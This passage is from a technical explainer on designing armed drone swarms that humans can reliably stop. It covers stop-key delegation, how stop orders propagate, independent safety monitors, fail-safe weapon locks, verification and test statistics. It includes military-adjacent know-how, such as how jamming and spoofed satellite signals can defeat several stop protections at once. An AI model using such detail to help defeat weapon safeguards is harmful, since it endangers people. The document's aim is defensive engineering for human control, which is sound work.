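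The same question arises between governments in a coalition. Suppose one country flies the 100 quadcopters and troops from four others are on the ground. If the swarm attacks an ally's soldiers by mistake, that ally should be able to stop it without first finding a liaison officer. The owner could give each ally a key that works only for holding fire, and only over that ally's sector. Because each key produces a different signature, the quadcopters can record who stopped them, and the owner can cancel a stolen key without affecting the other allies.

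Several people with stop keys can give overlapping orders. At 14:00:09 an ally orders the quadcopters to hold fire, and at 14:00:10 the owner, unaware of this, lifts an earlier hold. If the owner's order is just "weapons live", it also cancels the ally's hold. Each restart order should therefore identify the stop it lifts, and a quadcopter should unlock its weapon only when no other stop is in force. Each key holder also needs a separate series of order numbers, so that the quadcopters don't treat an ally's order 3 as older than the owner's order 42.

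The allies also have to agree in advance on who can lift a stop if the person who ordered it can't be reached. Quadcopters with ten minutes of charge left may run out of power before anyone finds a replacement for that person. For an armed boat that can stay at sea for three days, the allies need to name a successor, whose order to lift the stop should again require a second approval.

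## Which designs stop most reliably, and how can that be shown?

A genuine stop order still has to get through the swarm, and it does so most reliably if it goes straight to each unit's weapon lock, bypassing the part of the swarm that assigns tasks. If the order does go through that part, what can block it depends on which of the four forms of organisation the swarm uses. Suppose the operator orders all 100 quadcopters to lock their weapons, the order travels as ordinary instructions do, and each transmission takes a tenth of a second.

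| Organisation | Where the order enters | Single failure that blocks it | Time to the last unit | What units that miss it do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | The quadcopter that runs the planner | Loss of the planner, which leaves nobody stopped | 0.2 s | Finish their last task or follow a new planner |
| Ten squads with leaders | The ten leaders | Loss of one leader, which cuts off nine followers | 0.2 s | Follow their old leader or choose a new one |
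| Agreement by auction | Any quadcopter | None while the mesh holds together, though a lone unit can miss the order | About 1.2 s | Bid for the tasks of units that stopped |
| Local rules | Nowhere, unless every unit has a receiver for orders | A dead receiver, which cuts off one unit | 0.1 s with receivers | Move into the gaps |

Speed matters little here, because a quadcopter flies only 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. The designs differ far more in how they fail. If each transmission has a 99% chance of reaching each receiver and nobody repeats it, an average of about two quadcopters miss the order, whether it goes through a planner or squad leaders. But with the planner, one order in 100 stops no quadcopters at all, while with ten squad leaders, about one order in ten misses at least one whole squad. Repeating the order would fix these random losses but wouldn't help if the planner had crashed.

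A rule for replacing a lost planner keeps the swarm working, but it can also undo a stop. If the planner obeys an order to land before passing it on, its successor takes over the old plan and continues the attack. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue design with a similar feature. Each group of drones keeps its own copy of the task list, and if the network splits, each disconnected part elects its own executive. If an armed swarm split into three parts this way, the operator would have to reach all three to stop the attack, and a cancelled target would stay on the list of any part the operator missed.

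Designers can avoid most of these problems by broadcasting stop orders to every unit and having every unit relay them, however the swarm divides its work. A crashed planner then can't block a stop order, and the division of work mainly affects what happens to the tasks of stopped units. A planner has an advantage here, because the operator can remove the coach from one target list instead of 100.

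### A swarm that replaces its own leader

*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* describes robots that form a temporary hierarchy. Each robot starts as the "brain" of a group of one. Groups merge when they meet, with one brain giving up its role each time, until a single brain directs all the robots. Each robot exchanges messages only with the robots directly above and below it, passing sensor data up and instructions down. If the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it and pursues the same goals.

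The researchers used up to 12 real robots in their missions and larger swarms in simulation. In one set of simulations they cut all wireless communication among 65 robots for half a second, one second or 30 seconds, with 50 trials of each. In another they disabled the vision the robots use to keep their positions, for the same periods. The swarm re-formed and continued its mission in every trial, leaving at most three robots behind. In a harsher test, each robot had a one-in-three or two-in-three chance of failing permanently, and the remaining robots still reorganised every time.

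These experiments measured recovery, so their lessons for stopping are indirect. A stop order sent at the start of a 30-second outage would reach no unit until the link returned, and a quadcopter would have flown 600 metres by then. The order would then reach every unit still in the hierarchy. Three robots out of 65 correspond to four or five quadcopters out of 100, which would have no superior to pass them the order. A single failure can also cut off a whole branch. In the trials with real robots, when a flying robot failed, some of the ground robots below it lost contact with the rest.

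Replacing the brain automatically creates the same danger as a successor to the planner, unless the new brain inherits the stop as one of its goals. This should be easy to arrange, because the brain already sends its goals down the hierarchy.

Simulated swarms of up to 125 robots always formed a single hierarchy within the time limit, but swarms of 220 to 250 robots failed to do so in about a fifth of trials. A swarm that size could therefore have more than one "brain", the robot at the top of a hierarchy, and a stop command sent through one of them might not reach every robot.

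### The parts of a design built to stop

Since any single route for a stop order can fail, a swarm built to stop needs several protections that cover different failures.

| Part | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A stop circuit separate from the flight computer and planning software | Crashed or faulty software | An order that never arrives |
| A rule that every unit passes on a stop and no unit can reverse it | Units beyond the operator's reach but near another unit | Units with no neighbour in range |
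| A weapon lock that opens only with active permission | Units that hear nothing | Attacks before the permission ends |
| Preset limits of area and time | A control station that has failed or keeps renewing permission by mistake | Attacks inside the limits |

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes that search-and-rescue drones carry a safety monitor that runs on its own hardware and can override the software that coordinates the swarm. The monitor also has its own wiring to the flight computer, so a flood of messages on the main network can't block its commands. If the coordinating software crashes, the monitor puts the drone into a safe state.

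Giacomossi and colleagues calculate how many faults the monitor has to catch. They assume that the flight computer produces a dangerous fault once in 10,000 flight hours and that the monitor's own hardware fails dangerously once in 100 million. Their target is less than one uncontrolled crash in ten million hours. If C is the share of faults that the monitor catches, this requires

10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷,

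so C must exceed 0.9991. The monitor can miss at most nine faults in 10,000. If the flight computer failed ten times as often, the monitor could miss only nine in 100,000. The failure rates are assumptions, and Giacomossi and colleagues leave building the hardware, formally verifying the software and flying the system to future work. They also intend the design for drones of more than 10 kilograms, so it may be too heavy for small quadcopters.

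An armed swarm would need different rules from these rescue drones. In the proposed design, a drone returns to base if it loses contact with the other drones, but if the swarm loses contact only with its ground station, the drones replan among themselves and continue. They also take over the search areas of any drone that drops out. To be stoppable, an armed swarm should lock its weapons when it loses contact with its operator, even if its drones can still communicate with one another. The stop circuit should also have its own radio, as the Army's kill switch does, or at least a separate emergency channel like the one Taranta and colleagues describe for RISE.

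The rule that units can pass on a stop but not reverse it matters most when separated groups meet again. Suppose 40 quadcopters have received the stop and 60 have not. Under this rule, each unit stores the stop and repeats it to every unit it meets, so the 60 stop as well, and only a valid restart order from people outside the swarm can release the weapons. If units adopted the majority's state instead, the 40 would restart. The rule also spreads mistaken stops. A partial stop has to specify which units it applies to, so that the others relay it without obeying it.

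A weapon lock can enforce permission electrically as well as in software. In one such design, a spring holds the lock shut and only a current can open it. The circuit supplies that current only while a time-limited permission is valid. An expired permission, a flat battery, a cut wire or a crashed computer therefore leaves the weapon locked.

Preset limits already exist in laboratory swarms. *SwarmNxt* (2026), an open-source platform for research drones, has a safety program that monitors each drone and lands it if it leaves a set zone or if the estimate of its position becomes too uncertain. On an armed quadcopter, the same two conditions should lock the weapon.

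### Failures that defeat several parts at once

Four protections are less reliable than they seem if one failure can disable several of them. Jamming, for example, blocks both the stop circuit's radio and the relay between units. The lock and the preset limits still work because they don't need to receive a message.

False satellite signals can defeat protections that still work under jamming. They can make a quadcopter misjudge whether it is inside its boundary, and they can make an expired permission appear valid if the quadcopter also takes its time from satellites. A landing rule like that in *SwarmNxt* may not help, because a position estimate can be precise but wrong. A timer that starts at take-off would at least keep the time limit independent of the satellites.

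All four parts also rely on the same weapon lock. If dirt jams it open, neither an order nor an expired permission can close it. A second lock in series helps, but less than it would if the locks always failed independently. Suppose each lock sticks open once in 1,000 uses. If 5% of those failures have a cause that affects both locks, such as ice or a bad batch of springs, both stick open about once in 20,000 uses. If the failures were independent, both would stick open once in a million uses.

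A mistake in preparing the swarm, like the wrong software on the Golden Horde bombs, can defeat the protections on all 100 quadcopters at once. If one file contains the boundary, the duration of the permission and the keys for checking orders, an error in that file could leave every unit with the wrong limits and unable to recognise a stop order. Storing the limits in the stop circuit and having a second person read them back before take-off would reduce this risk. Using different software for the circuit and the flight computer would also help, unless both were built to the same mistaken requirement.

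### What engineers can prove before a flight

A test shows what a swarm did on one occasion. In model checking, engineers instead describe the system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and a program searches every possible sequence of states for one that breaks a requirement. If it finds one, it can print the steps.

A large swarm has too many possible states to check one by one. If each of the 100 quadcopters can be searching, bidding, attacking, relaying or stopped, the swarm has 5¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that earlier researchers who modelled each robot's controller closely could only check swarms of fewer than four robots. Engineers can reduce the problem to about 4.6 million combinations, which a computer can search, by counting how many quadcopters are in each state without tracking which ones. But the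 model then no longer records which quadcopters are near each other, so it can't show that number 37 is alone behind a ridge.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, used a model of this counting type for five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom. One requirement was that no robot ever enter a zone in front of the fire exit. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulation and ten in a more detailed one, and built models from the results. They then checked the models with PRISM, a model checker, and found that the robots broke the rule. In the simple version, they traced a breach 11 steps into a run of about 200. A breach was unsurprising, because the robots moved at random and the swarm had no means of steering them away from the exit.

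All the methods showed that the rule failed, but the simulations underestimated how badly it failed with real robots. In five 200-second trials, a real robot was in the forbidden zone for 73 seconds on average, compared with 46 in the detailed simulation. More than one robot was in the buffer around the zone for 44 seconds, compared with 11.

PRISM searched every path through the models, but a clean result would still have been limited by the data in them. Abeywickrama and colleagues had filled the models with averages over many simulated runs, sorted into five levels. A breach that never occurred in a simulation would probably not have appeared in the models either, and averaging can hide a rare one. Similarly, a proof that every quadcopter stops within five seconds would depend on the model's assumptions about radio shadows.

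A runtime monitor checks each action during the flight, so designers don't have to predict everything the swarm might do. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which every unit has two controllers. An advanced controller without a safety proof normally flies the unit. A switching program repeatedly checks whether the unit could reach an unrecoverable state within one time step. If so, it switches to a simpler controller that has a safety proof, then switches back once there is enough margin.

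In their flocking example the danger is a collision. Two units can still avoid one if

d − v²/4a ≥ d_min,

where d is the distance between them, v their closing speed, a the greatest deceleration each can manage and d_min the smallest distance allowed. Two quadcopters that fly straight at each other close at 40 metres a second. If each can brake at 5 metres per second squared, they need 40² / 20, or 80 metres, plus the minimum distance. The switch has to happen slightly earlier, because they also move between checks.

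Mehmood and colleagues prove that no two units will collide if every unit runs the system, all units move according to the same equations and the flock starts in a recoverable state. The proof also requires each unit to sense its neighbours' positions and speeds accurately. In a 50-second simulation of 15 units, units came too close to each other several times under the advanced controller alone. With the monitor they never did, and the safe controller was in charge only 2.47% of the time. The simulation was run only once with the monitor and once without, so most of the assurance comes from the proof.

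The assumption most likely to fail during a stop is that every unit takes part. If one of the two quadcopters has crashed software and flies on at full speed, it covers 80 metres in the four seconds and 40 metres that the other needs to brake to a halt. They therefore need a gap of 120 metres, and starting the stop when they are just over 80 metres apart is too late unless the healthy unit also swerves.

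A monitor on the weapon lock needs much weaker assumptions, because it doesn't depend on neighbouring quadcopters. Its rule could be that the lock opens only if no stop is in force and the permission has time left. The lock is either open or shut, and a stop is either in force or not, so if the permission has between 0 and 60 whole seconds left, there are 2 × 2 × 61 = 244 states. Engineers can check all of them, and the result applies to each of the 100 quadcopters separately. The check still assumes that the physical lock closes when the circuit signals it to.

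Designers can therefore make a swarm easier to verify by framing the most important requirement so that each unit can meet it on its own. Requirements that involve the whole group, such as "no unit takes over a stopped unit's target", remain hard to prove. *AERoS* (2023), a process for assuring the safety of swarms, recommends choosing the verification method to fit the requirement. It suggests physical or simulated tests for robots with a faulty wheel, whose motion is hard to model, and formal methods for questions such as how long robots remain in a given state. By the same reasoning, engineers should prove that the weapon lock's logic is correct and test whether ice jams the lock.

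### How many successful tests are enough

If a system works with probability R each time, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with 95% confidence after a series without failures, testers need Rⁿ to be no more than 5%. A system that was any worse than R would then have passed the whole series less than one time in 20. The number of trials is

n = ln 0.05 / ln R, rounded up.

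By this formula, a claim of 99.9% reliability requires 2,995 trials without a failure, and a claim of 95% requires 59. If one trial fails, the numbers rise to about 4,740 and 93. The nervous-system simulations had 50 successful recoveries from each length of outage, which supports a claim of only about 94%.

The number of trials needed depends on whether each trial tests one quadcopter or the whole swarm. If 2,995 tests of single quadcopters all succeed, they support 99.9% reliability for each unit. Even if units fail independently, every unit in a swarm of 100 would then stop only 90% of the time. Showing through unit tests that the whole swarm stops 95% of the time would require each unit to be about 99.95% reliable, which takes 5,841 tests without a failure. Testers could instead run 59 trials of the full swarm in which every unit stops each time, which is almost the same amount of testing,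 at 5,900 individual stops.

Testing quadcopters individually is equivalent to testing the full swarm only if failures are independent. Suppose the units' replies overload the mesh on one flight in ten, so that some units miss the stop. A quadcopter tested alone cannot overload the mesh, so it would pass all 5,841 tests. The full swarm would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of completing 59 trials without revealing the fault.

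Counting each quadcopter in a swarm trial as a separate test is just as misleading. Thirty flights of the full 100-quadcopter swarm produce 3,000 individual stops, apparently enough to claim 99.9% reliability for each unit. But if a shared fault disables the locks on 5% of flights, there is still a 21% chance that every unit stops on all 30. For faults shared by the whole swarm, the testers have only 30 results, enough to claim about 90% reliability.

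Tests of individual units are still the cheapest way to find weak locks, receivers and batteries, and they can cover temperatures and vibration that are hard to arrange for 100 aircraft in flight. Swarm trials should concentrate on what units share, such as radio frequencies, software, clocks and the control station. Testers can also cause failures deliberately, for example by shutting down the planner or a relay just before the stop order.

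The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If all 59 flights over flat ground without jamming succeed, that is little evidence that the swarm would stop in a valley with a jammer. To claim 95% reliability separately for open ground, hills, a city, jamming and the loss of a relay, testers would need 59 successful trials in each, or 295 in all. Changing the software that handles stops also weakens the earlier evidence, and testers may have to start again.

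A requirement that the whole swarm be 99.9% reliable would be very hard to test. At two swarm flights a day, 2,995 trials would take more than four years, and the developers would almost certainly change the software in that time. Evidence for a claim at that level has to combine swarm trials with proofs about the lock and tests of its parts. The claim then depends on the argument connecting this evidence, including the assumption that the argument omits no important shared failure.

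### What American test ranges demand

Test ranges have long needed a way to stop missiles and drones before they reach people outside the range. When a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs a flight termination system, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319, 2025) requires the system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence.

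Demonstrating 0.999 reliability in flight would take 2,995 successful trials, but the standard doesn't require them. Developers can meet the requirement by following its design rules, testing the components and checking the complete system before flight. This is sensible for a system that destroys the vehicle when it works, but it means the 0.999 is a prediction supported by engineering practice.

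The design rules for termination systems call for features similar to those of a stoppable swarm. No single failure may prevent termination, except the failure of a part with an approved exemption, such as an antenna. The system must have its own power and work independently of the rest of the vehicle, and a terminate signal should go directly from the receiver to the arming devices. A drone that flies itself needs a dedicated radio link for termination. If it loses that link, it must stay within the area that the range has cleared of people.

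The standard also requires that, on a multistage rocket, terminating one stage must not interfere with terminating another. A swarm needs a similar rule so that stopping a quadcopter that relays messages does not interfere with stopping the others.

Termination under the standard must be irrevocable, so it matches the harshest safe states for a swarm. A commander could hardly use it to pause an attack while checking whether a vehicle is a passenger coach. Range operators can also clear people from the area beforehand, which makes a falling aircraft much less dangerous than it would be over a town.

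The standard's figure is demanding for one missile but too low for each unit of a large swarm. For all 100 quadcopters to stop 99.9% of the time, each one's stop system could fail no more than once in 100,000 uses, even if failures were independent. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

Published stop rates for military swarms are hard to find. The Army's kill-switch tests don't provide one, because no drone flew in them. Even 20 flights of a whole swarm without a missed unit would support claiming only that the swarm stops at least 86% of the time. A useful report would give the stop rate along with the number of swarm trials, the number of units in each, the terrain and jamming they faced, and how many units missed the order. Armed forces may have such results, but they have reason to keep them secret, because the results could show an enemy the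 conditions in which it can cut the units' link.
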